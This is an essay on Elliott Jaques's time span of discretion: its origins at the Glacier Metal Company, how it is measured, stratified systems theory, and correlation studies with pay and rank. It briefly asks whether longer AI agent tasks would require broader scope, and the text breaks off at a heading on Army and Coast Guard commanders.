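# The time span of discretion and whether longer tasks need wider scope

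## How Elliott Jaques came to measure responsibility by time

The time span of discretion measures how much responsibility a job carries. It is the time from start to intended completion of the longest task that the jobholder must carry out on their own judgment. That task might take a day for a maintenance worker and ten or twenty years for the chief executive of a large company. Elliott Jaques, a Canadian psychoanalyst and social scientist, devised the measure in the 1950s at a British engineering firm and later built a general theory of employment hierarchies around it. In that theory, people in higher ranks work toward more distant results and also deal with more of the organization and the world outside it.

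Jaques (1917–2003) trained in medicine before working in industry. Gorman (2018), in *Elliott Jaques*, lists a first degree from Toronto in 1937, a medical degree from Johns Hopkins in 1941 and a Harvard doctorate in social relations in 1952. He was a founding member of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, which opened in London in 1946 to study how groups behave in organizations, and he led its first project. In 1948 the institute began work at the Glacier Metal Company, a maker of metal parts whose chief executive, Wilfred Brown, wanted the researchers there. Jaques remained connected with Glacier for many years. He later founded the School of Social Sciences at Brunel University and ended his career at George Washington University.

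### The pay disputes at Glacier

Laner, Crossman and Baker (1969) report that Glacier had recurrent quarrels over pay differentials, the differences in pay between jobs, even though its managers were sophisticated and enlightened. Their critical evaluation, *Measurement of Responsibility*, shares its main title with Jaques's first book on the subject. The three worked at Berkeley and spent about eighteen months trying out the time-span technique in factories around San Francisco Bay, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research.

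Like most firms of its kind, Glacier used job evaluation to set its rates of pay. In the points version, which dates from 1924, an analyst scores each job on several factors, adds up the points and uses a table to convert the total into a rate of pay. The usual factors are qualifications and skill, effort, responsibility, and working conditions. "Responsibility" has a narrow meaning here, mostly the damage a careless worker could do to equipment, materials or other people. Glacier's schemes worked well enough in ordinary times but tended to fail when a dispute became serious. Rather than revise them, Jaques dropped job evaluation altogether and looked for another way to compare jobs.

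Jaques complained that job evaluation is subjective and unreliable. Laner and colleagues thought he was wrong about reliability, because trained raters agree closely and a 1948 study found correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between different companies' schemes. They thought the weakness lay from the level of foreman upward, where nobody can write down a standard performance to score. Speed often does not matter in these jobs, quality may not show for a long time, and jobholders decide much of what their jobs consist of. Firms therefore set a rate for the particular manager rather than for the job. A new measure could help most in those upper ranks, although the disputes that prompted Jaques's work extended to the shop floor.

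The story of how Jaques hit on time comes from a strategy+business profile, *Elliott Jaques Levels With You*. Trade union leaders at Glacier had asked him to look into pay inequity, and for about a year and a half he went round the company asking people in confidence what they and their colleagues would earn if the firm were really fair. He expected disagreement, but people gave much the same figure for the same role. Jaques used the term felt-fair pay for the pay that a job holder says would be fair for the work of the role. He could not see what the figure depended on, because people could name it without being able to say what they based it on.

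Then three shop stewards, the union's representatives on the factory floor, came to him one morning with an answer. They said the difference between jobs had to do with time, since Glacier reckoned an operator's pay by the hour, a junior officer's by the week, a manager's by the month and an executive's by the year. Pay periods differ from task lengths, and Jaques took another two years to get from the stewards' remark to the idea that a role's value follows the length of its longest assignment. When he compared people whose roles had similar time spans, he recalled, the one on $80,000 smiled about it, the one on $60,000 thought the pay about right, and the one on $48,000 begged him to do something. The profile appeared roughly half a century after the events, and a British factory in the 1950s cannot have paid dollar salaries of that size, so the comparison is better read as an illustration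 of felt-fair pay than as a record of data.

### Four books

Jaques set out the method in *Measurement of Responsibility* (1956). In its opening chapter, *The Recurrence of Payment Disputes*, he described the problem as finding pay and status that give each person a sense of fair return and make economic sense for the firm. In a later chapter, *Notes on the Psychological Meaning of Work*, he predicted that where pay matches time span, "there will be freedom from grievances about differentials".

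Glacier's wage earners did not test this. Management tried hard to persuade them, but they refused to let time-span measurement replace rates won through collective bargaining, or replace job evaluation even on trial. Laner and colleagues were unimpressed by explanations such as resistance to change or fear of losing an advantage, which they thought came close to saying that workers prefer an unfair and irrational scheme to a fair and rational one. They suggested that wage earners expect pay to reflect physical effort, qualifications and experience as well as judgment, and that bargaining is useful to both sides for more than setting pay.

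The 1956 book also shows that Jaques was thinking early on about what a person has charge of, and not only for how long. In a passage that Bioss' *The Day of Judgement* quotes, he describes giving someone a job as handing over part of the organization's resources, which grow or shrink with the quality of that person's judgment. He hypothesized that wages and salaries are a fixed percentage of the resources under employees' discretionary control, and that this percentage equals the interest rate at which the organization can borrow. The organization behind his figures borrowed at 5 percent, so every pound of pay would correspond to twenty pounds of resources. Laner and colleagues set aside the question of whether this hypothesis is plausible.

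*Equitable Payment* (1961) expanded on the original method and showed how to question a manager to uncover standards the manager had never put into words. Jaques wrote his next book, *Time-Span Handbook* (1964), purely as a practical guide to measuring the level of work in a role and setting its pay. It also changed the rules of measurement, more than he acknowledged. By *A General Theory of Bureaucracy* (1976), his subject was the whole employment hierarchy.

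Jaques came to believe that roles in bureaucracies fall into a small number of bands of time span, which he called strata, and that human working capacity divides in the same places. "Bureaucracy" here is a neutral term for any organization that hires people into ranks to get work done, such as a hospital, a factory or a library. Its basic unit is the relation between a manager and a subordinate. The theory became known as stratified systems theory. *Measuring Levels of Work in Academic Libraries* (Gould, 1985) gives a good short account of it in this later form.

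### Prescribed and discretionary content

Jaques defined employment work as the use of knowledge and discretion to carry out tasks that a manager allocates, within limits that the manager and higher authority set. Those limits make up the prescribed content of a job, which is whatever the holder must do to a specification that someone else can check objectively. The discretionary content is the rest of the job, where no outside control takes the choice away from the holder.

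Laner and colleagues explain the difference with an errand. A foreman wants to send a newly hired junior operator to buy a special wrench. He tells the operator the size, quality, price range and perhaps the make, and he may add a deadline and the route to the shop. Each instruction removes a choice, provided that the foreman can check afterwards whether the operator followed it. If the foreman cannot describe the right tool in advance, or does not know who sells it, instructions are not enough. The errand then requires judgment, and he must send somebody more experienced or go himself.

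Failures in the two parts of a job become apparent in different ways. Anyone who checks can tell whether a janitor made the hourly rounds. A manager can detect slightly poor judgment only by comparing results with expectations, and only after small shortfalls have accumulated.

Nobody can measure the amount of discretion in a job directly, so a foreman's discretion can't be directly compared with a vice-president's. But Jaques noticed that managers and their subordinates both understood discretion to mean being left alone, without monitoring or spot checks. He reasoned that if people with more discretion go longer without a superior intervening, the length of that time can serve as an index of discretion. In Gould's summary, the argument is also psychological. Exercising discretion means putting up with uncertainty and anxiety about how one's choices will turn out, and the longer this lasts,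 the heavier the responsibility feels.

Laner and colleagues use the term "working hypothesis" for the assumption that being left alone for longer means having proportionally more discretion. They accept that the indirect evidence favors it, above all the fact that time spans lengthen toward the top of a hierarchy.

### From a list of tasks to a single number

Measurement begins with a list of the tasks in a role. In Jaques's sense, a task has an objective, a time when the manager assigns it or the holder starts it, and a targeted completion time. The target is the intended deadline, so a project that the manager expects in a year and receives in three is a one-year task.

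Managers seldom describe work in this form. They say that a subordinate "takes care of maintenance" or "sells our product", which names an activity with no end point. The analyst has to press them to replace a description like "trains new operators" with a more exact one, such as training a given number of operators each year to the minimum standard of a particular department.

The analyst's next step depends on who controls the order of work. In a single-task role, the superior decides what comes first, when each task starts and when it should be ready. The holder's discretion lies in balancing pace against quality on the current task, and the role's time span is the length of the longest task allocated. These roles still vary, since a superior may let someone finish several tasks in a fixed order before looking at any of them. Weak work on the first may then go unnoticed until the fourth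 is half done.

A person in a multi-task role has several tasks running at once and decides when to start, interrupt or resume each one, so they can borrow time from a long task to finish a short one. Whether they borrowed too much will not be clear until the long task falls due, so Jaques looked at the longest tasks rather than those in the middle of the range. The analyst identifies the extended tasks, meaning those due later than all the tasks before them, and takes the length of the longest as the role's time span, rather than that of the typical or most important task. A presentation due next week may be the hardest thing a person does all year and still not affect the result.

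The *Time-Span Handbook* describes a plant manager whose extended tasks last two, three and five years, so the role has a time span of five years. Laner and colleagues point out that these tasks involve planning, new equipment and extensions to the plant, and take up the manager's attention only now and then. Running the plant fills most of the working week, and the manager and his superiors all regard it as the main job, but in the Berkeley group's own interviews it produced no task longer than about a year and a half. Because a role's time span can depend on a small part of its work, an analyst who heard only about the main job would put this role at eighteen months instead of five years.

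Some duties have no date attached. The service manager of a car dealership cannot list next month's repairs, but each repair becomes a task when the customer commissions it and the two of them agree on a completion time. A company lawyer's task begins when the brief arrives, well before any appearance in court. Other duties seem to have no end. *Determining the complexity of a role*, a training talk for consultants who use the method, describes a manager who said that a subordinate was "always improving quality", with no deadline. The speaker asked whether the subordinate should be working on what quality would be in ten years, and the manager said that was impossible. The manager also ruled out a week. The speaker kept narrowing the range until they reached eighteen months. The target date moves forward as time passes, so the subordinate is always working on what quality will be eighteen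 months later.

The manager of the role supplies all these answers, because the manager will have to account for the subordinate's work. The speaker recalls a case in which a manager put a subordinate's longest task at eighteen months, while the subordinate spoke of a three-year project. The manager knew about the project, but it did not count because it was not part of the job. These interviews produce coarse figures. The *Handbook* rounds tasks of five years or more to the nearest year and tasks of two to five years to the nearest half-year. This rounding does not measure how far different analysts agree.

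### The invoice clerk, and a change of definition

In Jaques's original method, a task's time span ended at what he called the review point, rather than at its deadline. The review point was the time at which slightly substandard judgment would have built up enough for the manager to notice. The judgment had to be only slightly substandard because a manager hears about gross mistakes at once in any job.

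*Equitable Payment* works through the case of a clerk who checks invoices, and Laner and colleagues use it to show how an interview goes. The manager does not know how many invoices a day would be too few. Some take seconds to check, others an hour or more, and about 700 come in each month. So the interviewer suggests numbers, from one a day to a thousand. The manager says that five would be very slow and fifty very good. The manager would not want fewer than 30 and could not expect more than 35, so that range becomes the standard, and 28 or 29 a day is marginally substandard.

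If the clerk slips to that rate, after two working weeks the clerk will have checked about 285 invoices, ten or twenty short of the 300 to 350 the manager expected. The manager may just begin to notice, but will need another week or two to be sure enough that something is wrong to call the clerk to account. The review point therefore comes about four working weeks after the slippage began. That makes the job's time span four weeks, even though no single piece of work in it need take longer than a morning.

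In practice the manager would probably find out from other people rather than by counting. Another department reports that it is waiting, a customer complains, or a committee's secretary passes on displeasure about a late report. Much of the analyst's work under the old method was tracing these signals, which managers rely on without being fully aware of it. An analyst who missed one would overestimate how long the subordinate could go wrong before the manager found out.

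The 1964 *Handbook* replaced the review point with the targeted completion time. For a task with a definite product, the two more or less coincide. *Determining the complexity of a role* gives the example of a report due in nine months. Two months in, the manager can see that the writer has not started on a critical section and say so. But the manager can judge whether the report fully meets the standard only when it is finished. Marginally poor judgment can go unnoticed until then, so the deadline is also the review point.

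The new rule works less well for the invoice clerk. If the manager treats the month's 700 invoices as one task, the answer is close to the old one, but if each day's pile is a task, the answer is a day. The work itself gives no basis for choosing between them. Laner and colleagues found that completion times in many single-task roles were hard to establish and often looked arbitrary once established. They feared that analysts would end up using deadlines for managers and review points for everyone else, and treating the two scales as one.

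Practitioners seem to fall back on the older idea when a job has no long project in it. The speaker in the training talk once had to explain how an airline pilot, whose flights last five hours at most, could hold more than a junior role. He telephoned Jaques, who said that when he last measured pilots, their time span was eighteen months. The airline needs about that long to see from the record how well a pilot balances arriving on time against making the passengers nervous. The figure for air traffic controllers was six months, because a near collision is noticed immediately but a habit of being a little too slow or too fast takes that long to show.

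The *Handbook* also dropped the check against the subordinate's own account, so the interviewer needed to speak only to the manager. It narrowed the search to three areas likely to contain the longest task (regularly recurring work, development projects, and the training of new subordinates) and gave the result as a single value instead of a range. Jaques made these changes to speed up measurement. The old method required data on at least two complete cycles of tasks, and a vice-president's cycle can take five to seven years, so measuring one such role could take ten years of data or more. Laner and colleagues judged that the faster method was less reliable.

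### Four other lengths of time

Time span is the calendar time from a task's start to its intended finish, however much work the task takes. It is easy to confuse with other durations, such as hours worked. The plant manager's five-year task may need a few days of work a month. Someone who works twelve hours a day has a very short time span if each job ends by evening and their manager would notice any slackening within the week.

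Time span also differs from time in post. It is a measure of the role, so a newcomer who takes over a role with a five-year project has a five-year time span from the first day, and long service alone does not increase it. But the manager's behavior can change with service. If a manager listens closely to how a new receptionist handles the telephone in the first week and then gradually stops listening, the receptionist's time span grows, because slightly poor work could go on for longer before anyone noticed.

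The interval between reports causes the most trouble in interviews. If an analyst asks how often a manager reviews a subordinate, the manager will name a short period, since no manager likes to admit to leaving people unsupervised. A salesperson who reports on sales every three months does not necessarily have a time span of three months. In most such meetings the manager learns how things are going but waits for the result before judging how well the subordinate has used discretion. Some checks do shorten the span, however. The training talk distinguishes two kinds of four-year project. In one, manager and subordinate talk along the way, but the problem stays with the subordinate for the full four years, so the subordinate has a four-year task. In the other, the manager considers each completed phase before the next begins. Each phase is then a separate task, and the four-year project belongs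 to the manager.

Lastly, the time span of a task does not include how long its consequences last. If a manager asks for a forecast of conditions eighteen months ahead and wants it in two months, the forecaster has a two-month task. The manager can judge at the end of those two months whether the forecaster used a sound method. A participant at the talk objected that the thinking behind such a forecast covers eighteen months whatever the deadline. The speaker replied that it may or may not. Someone in a junior role can draw up a five-year plan by following a procedure if the parts of the problem hardly interact, although in most cases one would not give a five-year plan to a person who could not manage a five-year task. On this account, how far ahead people must look can still differ from how long they have to deliver.

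### Time and breadth

This definition does not include breadth, meaning the range of people, resources, functions and outside parties that a role deals with. Gould states explicitly that the level of responsibility in a role does not depend on the number of subordinates. Measuring the time span of every role in a company would also not show whether the people in those roles dealt with anyone outside it.

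Yet examples of long and short time spans nearly always differ in breadth too. strategy+business mentions a maintenance operator who finishes every task within a day, a purchasing manager who may need three months to settle a contract, and a marketing vice-president who takes two years to plan and introduce a new soap. The operator can do most of the work with tools and a machine, while the purchasing manager needs a supplier to agree, and the vice-president needs a product, a budget, and shops willing to stock the soap. Gould describes a similar general pattern, in which a longer time to completion brings a more complex path, more obstacles, more information to gather, and more tasks to organize.

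Jaques's higher roles look further ahead and also cover more ground. The definition of time span doesn't guarantee that the two go together, so if they do, that is a fact about organizations. Would AI agents also have to cover more ground as their tasks get longer? These agents are software systems that use an AI model to pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, and developers are giving them longer and longer tasks. Jaques made his measure for people in paid employment, and applying it to software goes beyond anything he claimed for it. But if longer tasks involve a wider range of dealings in any setting, then an agent with a month-long task should need to consult more people, draw on more resources and act on more outside systems than an agent with an hour-long one.

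## What becomes broader in higher roles

Jaques put the boundaries between his strata at time spans of three months, one year, two years, five years, ten years and twenty years, so a role with a time span of eighteen months is in stratum 3, whatever its title. He thought that each manager should be exactly one stratum above the people who report to them. If the gap is smaller, subordinates feel too closely supervised and start taking problems to their manager's manager. If it is larger, the manager expects too much too soon and gets drawn into detail. The table condenses Gould's description of seven strata.

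| Stratum | Time span | Typical role in business | What the work deals with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One day to three months | Shop-floor or office worker | A prescribed output; the holder chooses only the method and the order of work |
| 2 | Three months to one year | First-line manager | Individual situations, each of which needs an assessment |
| 3 | One to two years | Department manager | A continuing series of situations, and the procedures for handling them |
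| 4 | Two to five years | General manager | Gaps in what the organization provides, and new services to fill them |
| 5 | Five to ten years | Head of a subsidiary company | A whole field of activity, including the rules that define it |
| 6 | Ten to twenty years | Head of a group of subsidiaries | Whole social and theoretical systems, on a world scale |
| 7 | Twenty to fifty years or more | Head of a very large corporation | The same as stratum 6; Gould describes the two together |

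The time bands match those in the GO Society's review of *A General Theory of Bureaucracy*, Jaques's 1976 book. (The GO Society is an association of academics, managers and consultants that promotes his methods.) For the content of the work, Gould drew on Jaques and two of his colleagues at Brunel, Ralph Rowbottom and David Billis. Jaques described a level mainly by its time span and the kind of thinking it requires, while Rowbottom and Billis looked at what the organization gets from the work. Their *Organisational Design* defines the levels as an organization's possible responses to its environment, each "more complex, penetrating, and comprehensive" than the one below.

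In a city housing department, for example, a clerk in stratum 1 processes application forms by the rules. A housing officer in stratum 2 visits a family and decides what it needs. Someone in stratum 3 designs the procedure all the officers use to assess families, and someone in stratum 4 notices that the department has nothing suitable for families with a disabled child and sets up a service for them. The director, in stratum 5, works out what the city should be doing about housing. Each deals with a larger share of the city's housing need than the one before, but does not necessarily meet more people. The housing officer may well talk to more families in a month than the director does in a year.

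### Five kinds of breadth

In these descriptions, "broader" can mean that the holder of a higher role thinks more abstractly, commands more people, commits more resources, weighs a greater variety of functions and variables, or deals with more outside parties. Jaques's theory includes only some of these.

He was most explicit about abstraction. In his account, a person in stratum 1 works in direct physical contact with concrete things, while a person in stratum 4 works with models detached from any existing thing. Worth and Brooks (1983), in *Application of Time Span Boundaries and Managerial Strata to Military Organizations*, repeat his example of a designer who was asked to design a large machine that would do the work of an existing one on different principles, more cheaply and with more versatility. The designer had to describe the old machine entirely in terms such as forces, stresses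 and degrees of freedom, then put the machine out of mind and work with those abstractions, while remembering that somebody would eventually have to build the result. This is stratum 4 work, and the example doesn't require the designer to have any subordinates.

Jaques did not define a role's level by how many people it manages. Gould's version of the strata has a column for professional and technical specialists beside the one for managers, and the GO Society review reports that Jaques thought a manager might properly have anywhere from one to fifty or sixty direct reports. The theory does specify the number of layers. If each manager sits one stratum above their subordinates, an organization whose head works in stratum 5 has room for four layers below the head. The theory does not require those layers to contain many people.

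The role of resources is less settled. Jaques speculated about them in 1956 but left them out of the definition of time span, apparently expecting time to capture whatever mattered about them. That may be wrong. According to GO Society's summary, a thesis on two workplaces found that time span already reflected skill and experience, but that resources had effects of their own.

Jaques claimed that longer tasks involve more information and more subordinate tasks, so he asserted in general terms that the number of variables grows, but he gave no count. The idea that longer tasks also cover more functions comes mostly from the job examples. A department manager answers for one department and a general manager for several because of how companies divide up their work. A company could in principle give its longest project to someone who works within a single function.

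It is hardest to tell whether a role's dealings outside the organization broaden with level. Worth and Brooks report Jaques as holding that higher levels carry an "increasing scope of responsibility", which doesn't settle whether the scope extends beyond the organization. Rowbottom and Billis come closer to saying that it does, since they describe each level as a wider response to the environment. But they also point out that hospital porters, physiotherapists and doctors all work directly with patients, and that sales representatives and production workers are both at the bottom of the organization chart, although only the representatives spend their days with customers. Contact with outsiders is therefore common even at the lowest level. If anything about outside dealings broadens with level, it is the range of outside matters that the role must take into account, and the theory gives examples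 of this but no way to measure it.

### The headcounts in Jaques's table

Jaques did give numbers for headcount. Worth and Brooks reproduce a table from the 1976 book that sets out the maximum number of employees at each boundary between strata. The two right-hand columns below show how much each figure grows from the row above.

| Time span of the top role | Maximum employees | Growth in time span | Growth in employees |
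|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | – | – |
| 1 year | 50 | 4 times | 50 times |
| 2 years | 350 | 2 times | 7 times |
| 5 years | 2,500 | 2.5 times | 7.1 times |
| 10 years | 20,000 | 2 times | 8 times |
| 20 years | 150,000 | 2 times | 7.5 times |

Each maximum applies to an organization whose head works at the top of the stratum below the boundary, so the figure of 350 at two years is the maximum for an organization with three strata. This agrees with the GO Society review, according to which Jaques regarded a three-stratum enterprise of roughly 200 to 300 employees as the largest in which everybody can know everybody else.

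As the time span of the top role grows 20-fold, from one year to twenty, the maximum headcount grows 3,000-fold. If maximum headcount is proportional to a power of time span, the exponent is log(3,000)/log(20), or about 2.7, so doubling the time span would raise the maximum headcount a little more than sixfold.

The right-hand column suggests that this steep relation between time span and headcount comes from the number of units placed under each head. From the one-year row on, each added stratum multiplies the headcount ceiling by seven or eight, whether the time span doubles or grows by a factor of 2.5. Putting seven or eight maximum-size organizations from the stratum below under a new head at each stratum would produce the same ceilings. On average, each stratum multiplies headcount by 7.4 and time span by 2.1, and the exponent of 2.7 is the ratio of the logarithms of those two numbers.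 If Jaques had allowed each head only three units, the exponent would have been about 1.5.

The figures are also theoretical maxima rather than measurements from a sample of firms, so they don't show how many people a typical company employs when its chief executive has a ten-year task. A firm with 400 employees and a twenty-year research program would be consistent with the table.

### Counting resources and time together

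In 1956, Jaques conjectured that pay is a fixed percentage of the resources under an employee's discretion, which would have made breadth central to the theory. He based this on estimates for several positions with time spans from one day to ten years, adding up the resources that each holder controlled over the time span. Laner and colleagues noticed that these estimates express level of work in money, which they thought managers would find more meaningful than a length of time.

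The conjecture is hard to reconcile with the later table, which gives an equitable salary for each boundary alongside the headcounts. Salary rises about 13-fold, from $35,000 at one year to $450,000 at twenty, while maximum headcount grows 3,000-fold. If the resources under the top person's discretion include the working time of everyone below, pay cannot be a fixed percentage of resources in organizations near their maximum size. The conjecture could still hold if each person's resources exclude whatever they have delegated to a subordinate's discretion, but then it would no longer describe the breadth of the whole organization under the top role.

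In 1969 Edward Crossman, one of the three Berkeley researchers, built on the idea by proposing the span of resource deployment, which is the total of organizational resources that a manager lets a subordinate commit before checking whether the subordinate has used them well. The total includes the time of the subordinate and everyone who works under them, directly or indirectly. It also includes the staff services, equipment and buildings the subordinate uses, and supplies such as power. The analyst expresses the total in dollars. The measure is essentially the rate at which the subordinate commits resources multiplied by the time until the check.

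In an invented example, two roles each have a time span of eighteen months. A metallurgist must develop a new alloy with one technician and a small laboratory, at a total cost of $200,000 a year. The head of a delivery network must move its operations to new depots while running 150 drivers, their vans and several warehouses, at a cost of $20 million a year, with vans and buildings counted at their rental cost. The two roles are equal by Jaques's measure, and both belong in stratum 3. If their managers wait the full eighteen months before checking how they have used their resources, Crossman's measure is $300,000 for the metallurgist and $30 million for the head of the network.

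The interval before the check may differ from the time span, because Crossman defined tasks and review points differently from Jaques. If the delivery manager's superior checks every three months, the span of resource deployment falls to $5 million, still about seventeen times the metallurgist's. Someone who spends $1 million a year and goes unchecked for five years also has a span of $5 million. The total therefore can't distinguish a short horizon with large resources from a long horizon with modest ones, so anyone investigating whether horizon and breadth go together would have to record time and resources separately.

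The measure also leaves out some kinds of breadth. The metallurgist may be negotiating with four universities, two suppliers and a safety regulator, while the delivery manager deals almost entirely with the company's own staff. Those outside dealings don't affect the total unless they cost the company money.

Laner and colleagues liked the proposal because it counts every activity in a role, so an analyst who missed one rare task would make only a small error. But they did not think it was ready for practical use. Many details still had to be worked out, and they thought researchers might need time span to validate the new measure. They also thought the two measures might be complementary.

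### Horizons and outside dealings among American generals

The US Army gave Jaques the chance to study roles at the top of his scale. From 1979 to 1994 he worked with researchers at the Army Research Institute, where T. Owen Jacobs directed a research group. *Senior Leadership*, an annotated bibliography of the institute's research, describes the group as studying leadership from brigade command upward. Jacobs and Clement (2007) recount the collaboration's findings in *Contributions of Stratified Systems Theory to Military Leader Development and Organization Redesign*.

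Jaques began in the Office of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest level of the US military, and interviewed generals with one, two and three stars. Their time spans were three to four years, six to eight, and twelve to fifteen, respectively, each within the band that the theory assigns to the rank. He learned about the work of four-star generals from the others, and Jacobs and Clement list an observed span of 20 to 25 years for them. But they also write that Jaques did not find the expected outlook of more than twenty years in that office. He concluded that the office needed programs of 20 to 25 years if the services were to collaborate fully, so the figure seems closer to his recommendation than to an observation.

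The other horizons closely match the government's planning calendar. Six to eight years is roughly the period of the defense budget request, which gives specific funding for two years and projections for five more. Twelve to fifteen years matches the cycle in which officers develop concepts for future forces, and those concepts then guide spending on research and on expensive equipment.

A larger set of interviews, with 115 generals of all four ranks, gives more direct evidence about breadth. The table shows the percentage of generals at each rank who mentioned each subject.

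| Subject mentioned | Brigadier general (one star) | Major general (two) | Lieutenant general (three) | General (four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations with other services and allied forces | 25 | 45 | 54 | 73 |
| External perspective | 40 | 60 | 61 | 88 |
| Building consensus | 65 | 80 | 88 | 88 |
| Planning and envisioning | 25 | 40 | 64 | 88 |
| Understanding systems | 60 | 90 | 42 | 38 |

Outside relationships and long-range thinking both become more prominent with rank. The item in the last row becomes less prominent after the second star, which Jacobs and Clement interpret as a shift from running the organization toward the world outside it. The four-star generals talked about politics and economics at home and abroad, and the military's place in society. Jaques, Clement and colleagues (1986), in *Senior Leadership Performance Requirements at the Executive Level*, similarly held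 that work at this level requires an international perspective. Harris and Lucas (1991), in *Executive Leadership*, analyzed interviews with eight four-star generals and listed consensus building among the skills they needed. A general who must win over other services and allied governments cannot give them orders, so breadth at the top partly means depending on people outside one's command.

These percentages show what generals chose to talk about, which is weaker evidence than a count of the people and organizations they dealt with. The interviewers also worked within Jaques's theory and had him on the team.

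The time spans that the same generals gave were less orderly. As Jacobs and Clement print them, 27 of 47 major generals had spans under five years, compared with 10 of 27 brigadiers, although the theory gives major generals five to ten years. The column headings for these two ranks may have been switched. Lucas and Markessini (1993), in *Senior Leadership in a Changing World Order*, describe interviews from a larger project with 48 brigadiers and 26 major generals, which is nearly the reverse of those totals and has the same sum of 74. If the headings were switched, the share with spans under five years falls with rank, from 57 percent of brigadiers to 37 percent of major generals, 15 percent of lieutenant generals and none of the generals.

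Jacobs and Clement accepted the irregularities and offered several reasons for them. The Army might have promoted some officers too far or assigned some jobs to the wrong rank. They also suggested that time span may reflect how much money can go into a project each year more than the complexity of the work. A program that costs $10 billion and receives $1 billion a year will take ten years no matter who runs it. On this view, long horizons in a capital-intensive organization are partly due to how much the organization has to pay for.

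Jacobs gave examples in a 2006 interview, GO Society's *A Different Interpretation of Elliott Jacques' Levels of Work*. He said division commanders usually put their horizon at one or two years because they are thinking of their time in command and the Army's training cycle. When asked about the flow of resources, they say five to seven years. One corps commander insisted on two years until Jacobs asked about the infrastructure at his installation, then said about fifteen. The same role thus includes training work with a short horizon and building work with a long one, and under Jaques's rule only the building work would set the role's level.

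Jacobs also came to doubt that there were seven distinct levels of complexity and preferred three broad bands. Up to about the battalion, officers deal with people and things they can see, and they learn to make teams work. At brigade and division, they analyze and allocate resources among missions, using a mental model of events they mostly do not witness. Above that, they have to imagine what the force will need further ahead than anyone can plan in detail. The editors of the book in which Jacobs and Clement wrote added that nobody had found this grouping in other organizations, but they thought it was worth watching for.

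His longest-range example was a Chief of Naval Operations who wants another aircraft carrier, which would tie up money for the next 40 to 45 years. The time span of the role would run only until the date by which the admiral is supposed to have the ship in service. But the admiral still has to consider whether the Navy can afford the carrier over its whole life and what else it could buy with the money.

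## How well the pairing is established in human organizations

Most tests of Jaques's measure compare a role's time span with its rank, or with the pay its holder thinks fair. The correlations are high, usually between 0.75 and 0.95, where 1 would mean the two rise together in a perfect straight line. But none of the main studies counted the functions or outside parties a role dealt with. Their results support a link between time span and breadth only if rank or pay can stand in for breadth.

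Many of these studies are theses. The fullest guide to them is *Requisite Organization Annotated Bibliography* (Craddock, 2014), which runs to more than 2,200 pages and lists 134 doctoral theses on the theory. Craddock thinks the theory is "fundamental to the future of organization studies", and his comments tend to favor it. His tables are still useful because they give sample sizes and include several results that went against Jaques.

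### Correlations with pay and rank

In *Fair Pay and Work*, Richardson (1971) compared time span with felt-fair pay among managers at the Honeywell Corporation. Thomas Atchison had already made the same comparison among scientists and engineers at two US Navy research installations, and Gould later made it in academic libraries. Other researchers looked at rank. Tarold Kvålseth measured 29 roles for his 1971 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, which is the thesis on two workplaces that found a separate effect of resources. A few years later Hansen, a graduate student at Berkeley, measured roles in the Canadian air force, army and navy.

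The table gives their results. Gould's figures come from his own article and the others from Craddock.

| Study | Roles measured | Time span compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson | 180 middle managers in engineering, factory and administration | Felt-fair pay | 0.86 |
| Atchison | 108 scientists, engineers and mathematicians | Felt-fair pay | 0.90 |
| Atchison | The same | Civil service grade | 0.87 and 0.75 at the two sites |
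| Gould | 33 library posts | Felt-fair pay | 0.95 |
| Kvålseth | 29 roles, from hourly worker to supervisor | Rank of the role | 0.93 |
| Kvålseth | The same | Actual pay | 0.96 |
| Hansen | 130 air force roles, from private to lieutenant colonel | Military rank | 0.96 |
| Hansen | About 100 army roles, from private to major | Military rank | 0.84 |
| Hansen | 95 navy roles at equivalent ranks | Military rank | 0.74 |

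Hansen used an "index of order of association", which may not be comparable with an ordinary correlation. Even so, these figures are good evidence that time span is related to rank. The relation is strong in all of the samples, which include soldiers, librarians and engineers.

Gould's study is the easiest to examine closely. He drew 37 posts, 17 of them professional, at random from the staff lists of four libraries. He interviewed the holders and then pressed their managers for target completion times, usually over several interviews. He got time spans for 33 of the posts, ranging from two weeks to eighteen months. People with the same time span often gave similar answers about what pay would be fair. Of the nine with a span of eighteen months, seven thought $35,000 fair and two thought $30,000 fair. The five with a span of one year agreed less, giving answers from $25,000 to $34,000.

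All four posts without a time span were professional. Gould notes that the method can fail where managerial links are weak, as they may be among professionals, because the supposed manager may work at the same level as the subordinate. The correlation of 0.95 may therefore leave out posts that fit the theory badly.

The correlation between time span and felt-fair pay also depends on how the data are analyzed. George Krimpas collected 125 observations in ten British organizations, fitted a cubic curve, and got a correlation of 0.84. Cameron, a master's student, fitted a straight line to his data combined with Jaques's and got 0.59, though Craddock suspects that she counted 109 roles twice. In a 1990 thesis, Theocarakis got 0.97 from a linear analysis of Krimpas's data. Craddock puts the average across all studies at 0.89, but that average seems to leave out the 0.59 and to count Krimpas's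 roles twice by including both the 0.84 and the 0.97.

In a more recent test, *Level of work and felt fair pay*, Carraher and Chait (1999) studied two samples of public-sector employees, 152 people in all. They reported that level of work predicted actual pay and that felt-fair pay stayed stable over three months. According to Craddock, they measured level of work with a questionnaire instead of manager interviews, and defined felt-fair pay as the gap between actual and deserved pay, divided by deserved pay. His table lists their correlation between time span and felt-fair pay as 0.86, but he also describes this figure as a multiple correlation, which measures how well several predictors together match an outcome. Time span was the strongest predictor and accounted for 35 percent of the variance. That alone would correspond to a correlation of about 0.59, which is still substantial but well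 below 0.86.

### The dispute over Goodman

The best-known negative result comes from Paul Goodman, whose 1966 Cornell dissertation covered 141 people from foreman to general manager. He published the findings in 1967. As Craddock describes it, Goodman measured how much people lived for the future rather than the present and how far ahead they thought, but did not ask about the longest task in a role. The correlations of these two psychological measures with a person's level on the organization chart were only 0.10 and 0.20.

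Gould objected that Goodman had misunderstood time span by trying to measure it with a single-item questionnaire. This is a good objection because time span is a property of the role, not of the outlook of the person who holds it.

Craddock also points out that when Goodman counted levels by Jaques's definition instead of his own, the same measures gave correlations of 0.75 and 0.91. He accuses Goodman of burying these figures, and says Goodman abandoned his original conclusion in a 1973 book review. But using these correlations conflicts with Craddock's first reply, because if Goodman failed to measure time span, his high correlations are no more relevant to it than his low ones. Craddock nevertheless includes the high ones when he calculates an average correlation of 0.87 between time span and hierarchy level.

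Gould's objection also applies in principle to Carraher and Chait's result. If no questionnaire can replace the interview with the manager, supporters of the theory should set that result aside too.

### Army and Coast Guard commanders

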